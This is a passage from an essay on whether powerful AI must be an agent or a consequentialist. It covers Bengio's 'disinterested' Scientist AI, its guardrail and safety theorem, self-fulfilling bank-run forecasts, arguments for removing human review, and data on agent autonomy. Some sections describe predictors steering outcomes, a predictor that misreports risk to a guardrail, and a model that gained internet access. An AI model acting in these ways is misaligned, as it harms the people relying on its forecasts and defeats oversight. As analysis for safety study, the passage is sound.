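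The training data also need special treatment, because a language model that learns from sentences as people wrote them picks up their mistakes and possibly their motives. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes using software to convert nearly every source into a record that somebody said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record establishes that the society said this, and the system has to work out separately whether it is true. A manifesto or a threat would likewise become evidence about its author. The system would have to explain why someone wrote it, and would get no credit for producing similar text.

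A scientist also has to choose informative experiments, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo. Bengio and colleagues argue that people can derive experimental designs from probabilities without a reinforcement learning agent. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment has an even chance of a positive result on either theory, so running it would teach us nothing about which is true. Another has a 95% chance of a positive result on one theory and a 5% chance on the other. A short, ordinary program can get these figures from the predictor and recommend the second experiment. The program does the searching and comparing, while the predictor only supplies probabilities.

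Nobody yet knows how capable such a system would be. Researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular fields, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for the software that converts sources into records but no working method. The proposal is a good argument that a non-agent could in principle be very intelligent, but no one has built a Scientist AI that matches today's leading models.

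### A forecast that causes a bank run

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world when people believe its answers. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank fails. Publishing a forecast below 50% doesn't change that chance, but publishing one of 50% or more frightens depositors and raises it to 99%. So forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct once published.

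We can score the forecasts with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining. A forecast of 5% receives a penalty of about 0.05 if there is no run and about 3 if there is one, which averages to 0.20 when runs happen 5% of the time. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way. The last column assumes that forecasts are scored against old records of similar banks, 5% of which had runs, so no new forecast can affect whether those runs happened.

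| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Average penalty, scored after publication | Average penalty, scored on old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 4.4 |

An objective that rewards accuracy after publication favours the forecast that destroys the bank by causing a run, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than a small risk of one. The forecaster does not need to intend harm or understand what its forecasts do. If developers train it on thousands of banks and reinforce whatever scores well, it can drift towards alarming forecasts, just as a Pong program learns to move its paddle. The problem is worse if the forecaster does understand the effects of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy has a reason to make the world more predictable.

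Scoring forecasts on old records removes this incentive. A forecaster that gives banks like this one a 99% chance of failing scores very badly, since 95% of them were fine. But a forecast that ignores its own effects can mislead people who need to know what will happen after they read it. The 2025 paper's remedy is to have the AI predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. In the bank example, its answer would be 5%, which would remain correct after publication, but in other cases publishing the answer would make it wrong.

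The 2026 paper instead has the predictor treat publication as something that somebody does to the world. The predictor can then answer two separate questions, "How likely is a run if we publish 5%?" and "How likely is a run if we publish 99%?" The correct answers are 5% and 99%, and it gains nothing in training from either coming true. In symbols, a forecast *q* is consistent if

*q* = Q(run | do(publish *q*)),

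where Q is the predictor's answer and "do" means that someone sets the forecast from outside. Without the "do", hearing that a careful forecaster had said 99% would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

Both 5% and 99% pass this test. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to ordinary code that sits outside the predictor and must follow written rules people can inspect. If the rule were to prefer the consistent forecast with the lower risk of a run, the code would pick 5%.

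Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose another bank has an 80% chance of a run, and a central bank guarantees its deposits whenever the forecast is 50% or more, which cuts the chance to 1%. Publishing 80% would make the true figure 1%, but publishing 1% would leave it at 80%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could then publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. Here that is just under 50%, which is wrong by about 30 percentage points. A forecast of exactly 50% would be wrong by 49 points but would trigger the guarantee, so whoever writes the rules has to decide whether accuracy or protecting the bank matters more.

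### Training that is blind to consequences

Bengio and colleagues call their predictor "disinterested" because no part of its training may reward, penalise or select it for the consequences, real or predicted, of using its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Less obviously, it also rules out releasing several saved versions of a model and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. If one version's alarming forecasts had caused some bank runs, developers might well keep that version because its forecasts had come true.

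The predictor can still learn about consequences. It can predict what would happen if a government banned a drug or if its own forecast appeared in a newspaper. Developers may record what happened after it gave an answer and add those records to the data for a later model, but they must not use the results to adjust or select the current predictor.

The paper also states this condition mathematically. It considers every way of relabelling the possible histories of the world that changes only their futures and preserves how probable everything was before the data came in. A predictor is "consequence-invariant" if, whenever such a relabelling turns question *x* into *x*′ and answer *y* into *y*′, the predictor gives *y*′ on *x*′ the same probability that it gave *y* on *x*. Training is invariant if it treats each predictor and its relabelled version alike. The idea is that if a system favoured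 one future over an otherwise equivalent one, this would show up as a difference in how it treated the two.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step up, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop the predictor from steering the number. It could steer it to 7 by forecasting "probably up" below 7 and "probably down" above it. Relabelling the futures by swapping up with down and positive with negative turns a step up from 3 into a step down from −3, so an invariant predictor that favours up at 3 has to favour down equally strongly at −3. But steering to 7 requires favouring up at both 3 and −3, so no invariant predictor can do it.

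The predictor could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The paper notes this limitation and says that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable relabellings exist, which it does not analyse. A bank run and a quiet week are not obviously mirror images, so it is hard to say how much the condition would restrain a predictor's answers about banks.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, because it depends only on the past data and the starting probabilities, and the relabellings change neither. A real predictor only approximates that ideal and will make lopsided errors during training, so they apply the requirement to the training process and not to every intermediate predictor. They admit that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a training process meets the formal condition, and they have not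 yet fully worked out how that condition relates to the plain-language ban.

### The code around the predictor

The predictor has no memory of earlier questions and takes no actions. A separate program, the scaffold, selects its questions and determines what happens to its answers. The scaffold includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates to determine whether an answer is too dangerous to release. The guardrail compares the probability *p* of a specified harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld, expressing both as log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

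For the first bank, publishing nothing leaves the chance of a run at 5%, or −2.9 in log-odds. Publishing a forecast of 99% raises the log-odds to 4.6, an increase of 7.5 that any sensible limit would block. Publishing 5% causes no increase, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail plainly blocks forecasts based on their consequences. This is deliberate, because its aims are in code that people can read and change, while a neural network's aims, if it has any, are somewhere in billions of numbers.

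But a guardrail is only as honest as the predictor behind it. A predictor that secretly favoured some disaster could report a low risk whenever a high one would get in the way, and the paper's main theorem addresses this possibility. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then says that, at any point in training,

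probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* and *C* are defined by grouping all the predictors that training could start from into narrow bands by training score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the most that training can multiply any band's share. If *R* is at most one in a billion and *C* is at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, because a limit that holds in every band also holds for their weighted average.

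The argument therefore depends almost entirely on *C* and *R* being small, which the paper argues for but does not prove. It argues that *C* is small because nothing in consequence-blind training selects for dangerous predictors, and that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

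Bengio and colleagues call that figure illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is still misleading about how such failures might happen, because mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that people who make jokes are never in danger could make thousands of those mistakes at once. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors hardly affected the training score. They add that experiments could show that *R* is too large but could not certify that it is small.

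The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, which draw only on the data. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, a predictor that helps people make it might not count as dangerous. The authors give a simpler result for readers who doubt their claim about *C*. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and its guarded use becomes as safe as the posterior's would be. That requires the posterior's guarded use to be safe enough, which the authors assume.

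### When the whole system is an agent

Turning a Scientist AI into an agent would not be difficult, and Bengio and colleagues explain how. A user writes a program that repeatedly queries the AI about what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. The 2026 paper also accepts that the predictor and its scaffold may together form an agent even if the predictor alone does not.

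Such a loop doesn't show that intelligence requires agency. The predictor would be just as intelligent without the loop, and an encyclopedia doesn't become an agent when a person acts on its advice. But the loop does make it less reassuring that intelligence can exist without agency. Someone could write "make as much money as possible" in the scaffold, in plain English that any auditor could read, and a strong enough predictor might still find ruthless ways to do it. The 2025 paper concedes that if people ask for plans of action, the dangers of goal-seeking could return even though nobody trained the system with a reward.

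A guardrail could block many of those plans if the user leaves it on. Bengio and colleagues would require it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and they say technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. The 2026 guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

It also stops applying if a developer trains the predictor on how well the loop performs. A company whose trading program loses money might try the obvious improvement of rewarding the predictor for profitable trades. That training would select the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it could learn to give whatever forecasts move the market in the company's favour.

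## The view that agents will be built because they work better

Many people who accept that intelligence could exist without agency still expect the most capable AI systems to be agents, because agents are more useful and learn faster. On this view, agency is inevitable only in the weak sense that markets and training favour it. Gwern makes both arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic argument is that customers will prefer a system that does the job to one that tells them how to do it. The other is that agents learn faster, so even somebody who wanted only good answers would have a reason to build one.

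Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a similar position in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They accept that a superintelligent "oracle", which answers questions and has no goals of its own, is possible in theory. But human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in supervising deployed systems, and they think this pushes developers to make systems more autonomous. They expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents. They don't try to measure how strong this pressure is, but they warn that a system relies more on its own internal objectives when people correct it less often.

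### Waiting for a person

Gwern argues that the better an AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person who works alongside it. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a person causes half the delay in a trading system, for example, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Or suppose an AI takes ten minutes to process a batch of insurance claims and a clerk takes another ten to check the results. Making the AI ten times faster cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and also removing the clerk cuts it to one.

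Human review also stops helping once the reviewer makes more mistakes than he corrects. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to it and picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern says, wins increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. A chess game has a clear result, but it is much harder to tell whether a human reviewer improves decisions about parole or hiring. An employer could therefore easily drop the reviewer too early or too late.

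Gwern's other economic point is that people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for a route wants to reach a destination and would prefer not to drive. He cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using a reinforcement learning system that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could lead users "toward a different state". The new system still only recommends videos, so a company can get some of the benefits of an agent from software that looks like an adviser.

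*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that requiring approval for every action is a poor compromise because it can remove the whole value of delegating. Approval requests can also fail as a safeguard if they are too frequent, are too technical, or arrive after the agent has made the important decision.

### Ten tests or two thousand

A small example illustrates the argument about learning. A manufacturer wants to know the temperature above which a ceramic part cracks. That temperature is between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test heats a new part to one temperature.

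A passive learner receives results from tests at temperatures that someone else picked at random. The threshold lies between the highest temperature at which a part survived and the lowest at which one cracked. After *n* tests, this gap averages roughly 2,000/*n* degrees, so narrowing it to one degree takes about 2,000 tests.

An active learner starts at 500 degrees. If the part cracks, it tries 250 next, and if not, it tries 750. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to 1,000/2¹⁰, just under one degree.

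| Gap wanted | Each test chosen after the last result | Evenly spaced tests planned in advance | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 degrees | 4 | 9 | About 20 |
| 1 degree | 10 | 999 | About 2,000 |
| 0.001 degrees | 20 | 999,999 | About 2,000,000 |

Planning the tests in advance only halves the number needed compared with random testing. Nearly all of the saving comes from choosing each test based on the previous result. If ε is the final gap as a fraction of the original range, the active learner needs about log₂(1/ε) tests and the passive learner about 2/ε. Gwern takes the general result from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles and acknowledges that it describes a toy problem. Real parts vary, and one with a hidden flaw could crack at 300 degrees and send the search into the wrong half of the range. For messier statistical problems, Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more over simple designs,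 which is useful but far less than 200 to one.

Random data are sometimes almost useless. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip a cup, so a record of its movements may contain no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, corrects for its errors and tries again can make progress. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* makes the same point about AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, and concludes that inquiry is itself a form of agency.

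Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting isn't worth it. The two could still be equally good, and the proof compares the best possible systems, while developers have limited budgets. Gwern admits that training a system to make all these choices can take much more computing and is harder to implement.

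### What a learner has to control

The program that finds the cracking temperature would take only a few lines of code. It chooses actions, but all it can do is name a temperature, and nothing in it would lead it to acquire a second furnace. Calling it an agent in the same sense as a system that runs a company would hide most of what people disagree about.

Most of the useful "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. A training program can choose the next examples, or a better design for the network. Only the actions at the end of the list affect the outside world. Today's language models all choose what to focus on, through a mechanism called attention, but this doesn't steer anything in their surroundings. Under the definition of agency used here, most of the list therefore shows only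 that good learners make choices, not that they are agents.

Gwern would reply that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that a system that controls more layers can do more. That seems right, but how many layers a system needs to control depends on the problem. *Agency in Humans and AI* notes that people don't usually count AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an agent. AlphaFold could learn from structures scientists had already worked out. The argument is stronger where nobody has gathered the data, as in a new science. Even there, a separate program could choose the experiments using a disinterested predictor's probabilities, as Bengio and colleagues propose. The laboratory would then contain an agent, but possibly a narrow one.

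Genewein and colleagues discuss a less restricted kind of learner, the "knowledge-seeking" agent, which takes whatever actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. They think such agents would avoid irreversible changes and tend to cooperate, because one party can use knowledge without leaving less for others. But telescopes, laboratories and computers are scarce, and an agent that wanted to know as much as possible would have a reason to compete for them. A system that chooses queries becomes an agent in the wider world when it may also decide which questions to pursue and how to get the means to answer them.

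### How far products have moved from answering to acting

The best evidence for the economic argument is what people install and how they use it. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some tools let an agent read data, some help it analyse, and action tools let it change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools from commercial publishers.

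These changes are large, but downloads don't measure how much the tools are used. Stein could match download figures to only about a fifth of the servers that host the tools, and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software development and IT accounted for 90% of server downloads. High-stakes tools were relatively rare outside finance, and the medical ones typically processed images rather than authorising prescriptions.

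Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines behaviour more directly, using records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, roughly the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust mattered as well as growing ability. In a later report, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

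The same records contain evidence against a simple trend towards autonomy. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners, so they seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. A person appeared to be involved somehow in 73% of tool calls by all the agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, although Anthropic says its method overcounts this. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex ones, as we would expect from Gwern's argument about delay. Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits if they look both popular and well supervised.

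Gwern writes that autonomous agents are what "we and the free market want". Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), however, distinguished between how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions, and they wanted to keep some activities partly for themselves because they enjoyed taking part. Such preferences may keep people involved in holiday planning more than in invoice processing, which few people would miss doing and where a competitor can undercut any firm that pays for human involvement.

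### Who pays for mistakes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not follow from capability. Gwern's argument is compatible with this, because the pressure he describes acts on the people who make the decision. Laws can act on them too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of the choice. If an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without human review, the expected cost per action is

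*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how much unreviewed errors compound each other. The cost is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With a review cost of $1 and *β* = 1.5, the results are as follows.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed |
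|---|---|
| $0.15 | 100% |
| $0.30 | 78% |
| $0.60 | 22% |
| $1 or more | 0% |

A company will count only the harm it has to pay for. If a new liability law raised its expected bill from 30 to 60 cents per action, it would go from reviewing about a fifth of actions to reviewing almost four fifths. But if developers then halved the agent's error rate, the company would again leave 78% of actions unreviewed. The model is conceptual and its numbers are only illustrative, but it shows how liability could temporarily reverse the pressure to let agents act without review, and why the rules might have to become stricter as agents improve.

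Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain. Drexler, by contrast, expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically. Genewein and colleagues think large, visible accidents could make further steps towards superintelligence politically or commercially impossible. They also say that countries that adopt powerful technologies gain influence over those that hold back, which pushes the other way.

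### The pauses of 2026

Developers did hold back for a time in 2026. In September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and thezvi noted a rapid rise in agents that buy and sell things (*AI #196*).

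Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an accident. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to extend the delay if progress on security was too slow.

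So a leading company can pause for weeks despite competition. But neither pause showed whether the company would give up agents, because both delays affected training and internal work, while customers could keep using the agents they already had. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage that produces a predictor, so its decision is better evidence about the pressure to build more capable models than about the pressure to build autonomous ones. OpenAI interrupted the stage that trains models to act, but restarted it within two weeks.

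The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian market report, calculates that only 27% of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Slower development could therefore please shareholders by letting Anthropic earn more from the models it already had. A harder test of restraint would be for a company to replace a profitable agent with an adviser while its rivals kept selling agents. Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough, and UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure that all companies comply.

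## The view that agents need not be consequentialists

Even if nearly every powerful AI system turns out to be an agent, such systems might not choose all their actions based on expected results. People who doubt that agents must be consequentialists argue that other considerations can also determine what an agent does, and can sometimes outweigh the results, without making the agent much less capable. An agent still has to consider what its actions will lead to if it is to build a bridge or catch a train, and hardly any of these doubters think a capable agent could ignore consequences altogether.

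### Refusing to lie and preventing lies

Nadia works for a furniture company. Five of her colleagues are each about to phone a customer and falsely claim that a sofa has passed a fire test. If Nadia falsely tells them that an inspector is listening to the calls, all five will tell the truth. She could instead complain to the manager, who has an even chance of stopping the calls in time.

Doing nothing leads to five lies, complaining leads to 2.5 on average, and lying to her colleagues leads to one. An agent that wants as few lies as possible therefore lies. An agent with a rule against lying crosses that option off before comparing any results, and then picks the best of what is left, so she complains to the manager. In symbols, the first agent picks the action *a* with the lowest expected number of lies, while the second picks *a* to

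maximise EU(*a*), subject to *a* not being a lie,

where EU is expected utility. The rule-follower still makes forecasts, and she can be as clever as she likes about finding honest ways to stop the calls. Yudkowsky's objection that a rulebook would need an entry for every circumstance has less force here, because the rule only has to exclude actions and the search does the rest.

Perhaps Nadia simply minds her own lies more than other people's. To test this, suppose instead that pretending to be ill tonight would get her out of a dinner where she knows she would tell five lies.

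| Agent | One lie would prevent five by colleagues | One lie would prevent five of her own |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises everyone's lies | Lies | Lies |
| Minimises her own lies | Refuses | Lies |
| Refuses to lie | Refuses | Refuses |

The agent in the last row isn't minimising lies of any kind. (We could still invent a utility function that reproduces her choices, but whether that would make her a consequentialist is a separate question.)

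Rules are harder to apply when an action only risks breaking them. A delivery robot that must never do anything that might injure someone could not drive at all. If its rule forbids only trips with more than a one-in-a-million risk of injury, it can make a thousand trips just under the limit, with a total risk of almost one in a thousand. An agent that compares outcomes can weigh the risk of each trip against the benefit, but the robot needs another rule to limit the total risk.

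Rules also have loopholes. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an essay on why making AI safe is hard, argued that an agent with other goals besides its rule will in effect look for ways around the rule and see them as clever ways to satisfy everything at once. Nadia, for example, could truthfully remark that inspectors sometimes listen to calls. The commenter compared such rules to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop people from paying someone else to do it. An AI that objects only to doing the killing itself has no particular reason to give its successor the same objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live does.

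Byrnes replied that someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot does the killing. He wasn't sure whether this sense of responsibility would survive a determined search for loopholes. Another commenter thought a person of real integrity doesn't look for loopholes, and suggested that your future self is also a successor. These replies work better for broad traits like loyalty than for narrow prohibitions, so several opponents of the claim that agents are inevitably consequentialists base their case on character or practice.

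### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues more radically that rational people don't have final goals and instead act from practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice is a network of actions, habits, standards for judging actions, and resources, all of which develop and sustain one another.

Grietzer argues that a mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, a pattern he sums up as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". If her goal were instead a world with many good theorems in it, doing mathematics would be only a means, and it would be hard to say where the good of a mathematical life lies. If the activity were good regardless of what it led to, it would be a kind of ritual, but mathematicians want to advance their subject.

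Grietzer takes his account of excellence from the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. Suppose a mathematician can either settle an isolated puzzle by a long calculation or develop a definition that would connect several fields. She senses that the definition is "on to something" and chooses it. She might choose it because it is better mathematics or because it will produce more good mathematics later. Grietzer thinks that this usually makes no practical difference, because the most excellent mathematical actions are also roughly the best for the future of mathematics. An odd exception would arise if a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematics if a great mathematician did some long division by hand. The long division would then be the most useful mathematics to do, even though it would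 not be excellent mathematics.

The restriction to mathematical actions is essential. Someone who wanted to maximise future mathematics might find that blackmailing a finance minister worked better than proving theorems, an option that someone who promotes mathematics mathematically would not consider. Grietzer argues that this restraint can even produce better results. If every scientist tried to spread what he believed by whatever means worked, science would fill up with fraud, threats and bribery. When scientists submit their work for others to judge, the field can correct individual mistakes.

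A consequentialist can accept all this and recommend honest science because of its results. Grietzer replies that quantities like "total philosophical excellence" mean little outside the practice. An admirer of Aristotle who tried to maximise such a quantity would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, a question a working philosopher never needs to answer. But this reply doesn't answer a consequentialist who values something outside the practice, such as curing diseases, and supports honest science because it cures more of them.

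### A score that favours the present

Grietzer extends the pattern to virtues like honesty and kindness, which he treats as practices that apply to everything a person does. He also suggests a decision rule. An agent devoted to honesty gives each action the score

*f*(honesty of the action) + *g*(expected honesty of the agent's later actions),

where neither term can exceed a fixed limit and *g* has the lower one. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and an adviser has to tell a client about a failing project.

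| Option | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, in a way that guarantees a lifetime of honest work | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Say everything at once, and lose the client | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Give the main facts now and the details tomorrow | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

The adviser accepts slightly less openness now in return for more later. But no amount of later honesty could make up for the lie, because the second term never exceeds 3. Nadia's rule, by contrast, allows no trade-offs.

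Grietzer's definition of a consequentialist also helps here. Two complete histories of the world could differ only in whether the adviser tells that lie. Unlike the adviser, a consequentialist by this definition would give the two histories nearly the same value, because the act itself counts for little and the rest of the history is identical.

Grietzer expects such agents to be more stable than agents that promote a value by any means. He describes a government that sets up a secret police force to kill opponents of democracy, and raises the force's budget whenever it reports finding one. The force may grow until it distorts the government it was meant to serve. When democratic methods succeed, they strengthen the habits they depend on. More generally, learning and natural selection reinforce whatever worked, so a value is safer if the methods that succeed are examples of it.

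This mechanism is plausible, but it works only if kind or honest methods succeed often enough. A confidence trickster also learns from his successes to keep tricking people, and Grietzer accepts that some harmful practices can spread themselves too. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since other mathematicians can check a proof and use it. Even in mathematics, though, it is hard to say which actions are part of the practice. Grietzer thinks it is a complicated question whether a mathematician is still doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines.

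### Motives that depend on the situation

A person's motives may not form a single system. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's "shard theory" starts from how the brain learns. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of someone whose joke makes a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, in this case around friends. *Shard Theory*, a wiki entry, applies the same account to artificial neural networks, in which circuits that lead to reward become more likely to activate on similar inputs.

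A child with a shard for juice and a shard for friendship may grab the carton when alone and share it when a friend is there. The child need not calculate how much juice and friendship are worth overall to make either choice. But this is a better argument against a single overriding goal than against consequentialism. The juice shard makes the child favour whichever plan they expect to lead to juice, so a person made of shards could still choose largely by outcomes, while caring about many different ones.

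Pope's podcast interview with Filan (2023) bears more directly on the consequentialism claim. Pope thinks people use their values to compare plans, but that values also affect which plans come to mind. When people think about getting someone's mother out of a burning building, they imagine firefighters carrying her out. They don't imagine an explosion that throws her body clear, so they never have to compare that outcome with the others. This resembles Nadia crossing off the lie, except that nobody wrote the rule down and the person may not know it exists.

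A filter that keeps horrible plans out of mind can also keep out true predictions. In Pope's other example, an experimenter penalises groups of beetles for breeding too fast. When asked what will happen, people tend to think first of the beetles restraining themselves, but this gets the evolutionary biology wrong. A very capable agent would probably have to imagine horrible plans, if only to stop other people from carrying them out, and it would then need some other reason to reject them.

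### Preferences about more than the future

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't think it has to be purely consequentialist. In *Foom & Doom 2* he uses the word only for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action ends, especially long after. This is narrower than the sense used here, which covers any expected outcome. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. For example, an AI that wants its user to end up with power might lock the user up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over years later. That plan wouldn't work for an AI that wants the user to keep power throughout. Byrnes strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about the future, but thinks it could have other kinds too.

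Byrnes considers three reasons why someone might expect only pure consequentialists. One is that they would outcompete everybody else. Byrnes replies that an AI doesn't need to be a pure consequentialist to win. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't one, but Byrnes is confident that an AI equal to a million fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could prevent anyone from ever building a rival. His argument assumes that one AI gets far ahead. If many AI systems of similar ability competed for decades, even a small handicap might matter.

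Another reason is that the competition might happen inside a single mind, with an AI's preferences about the future gradually displacing its other preferences as it reflects. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated. He says people who find it convincing often picture the other preferences as rules that the AI follows grudgingly. But a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all of his intelligence and creativity into being one.

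Byrnes takes the argument from training most seriously. Training favours whatever scores highest, and in the limit that may be a system that pursues its score by any means. He expects AI that learns as brains do, and for that kind of AI he thinks the argument points to "something real and scary". He thinks the social instincts that make most people decent come from a different kind of reward from those that AI developers normally use. He therefore makes only the modest claim that an agent with other preferences is possible but won't appear unless developers learn how to make it.

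Few people may hold the purest version of the consequentialism claim. Byrnes originally attributed it to Yudkowsky, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that people sometimes spend money on theme parks even though money is useful for almost any later goal, and said nobody he knew thought rational agents could care only about the distant future. Byrnes wasn't persuaded about Yudkowsky but added a caveat to his essay.

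### The human example

People are the best evidence that capable agents need not be pure consequentialists. They have founded companies and sciences while keeping promises that no longer benefited them and refusing bribes that nobody would have discovered. Their example refutes the version of the consequentialism claim that says no agent can do difficult things unless expected outcomes settle all its choices.

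They don't refute weaker versions. People may follow rules partly because they forecast badly. Someone who decided afresh whether to keep each promise would often make mistakes, tending to err in his own favour, so he does better to keep his word. An agent that could forecast much more accurately would need the rule less. People also give up many of their rules when the stakes are high enough. Most would lie to a murderer about where his victim was hiding, so the average person is more like Grietzer's adviser, with a higher limit on the second term, than like Nadia.

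How much the human example tells us about AI depends on where human motives come from. Pope told Filan that the brain learns much as modern AI systems do, mostly by predicting what it will sense next, with a smaller amount of learning from reward to steer it. He sees no good reason to think developers could give an intelligence any goal they liked, and he notes that GPT-4 did not come to want accurate predictions just because its training rewarded them. On this view, people's mixed, situation-dependent motives are a good guide to what AI training will produce.

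Byrnes agrees that the brain learns from rewards, but thinks much depends on people's innate social drives. He imagines watching Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer without social drives learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with what others do, and some respect or contempt for Ahmed. An AI without such a pull might follow a norm in the 95% of cases where doing so benefited it and break it in the other 5%. If Byrnes is right, people are evidence that the right rewards can produce an agent that cares about norms for their own sake, but not of how many other sets of rewards would.

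### Planning in the service of a trait

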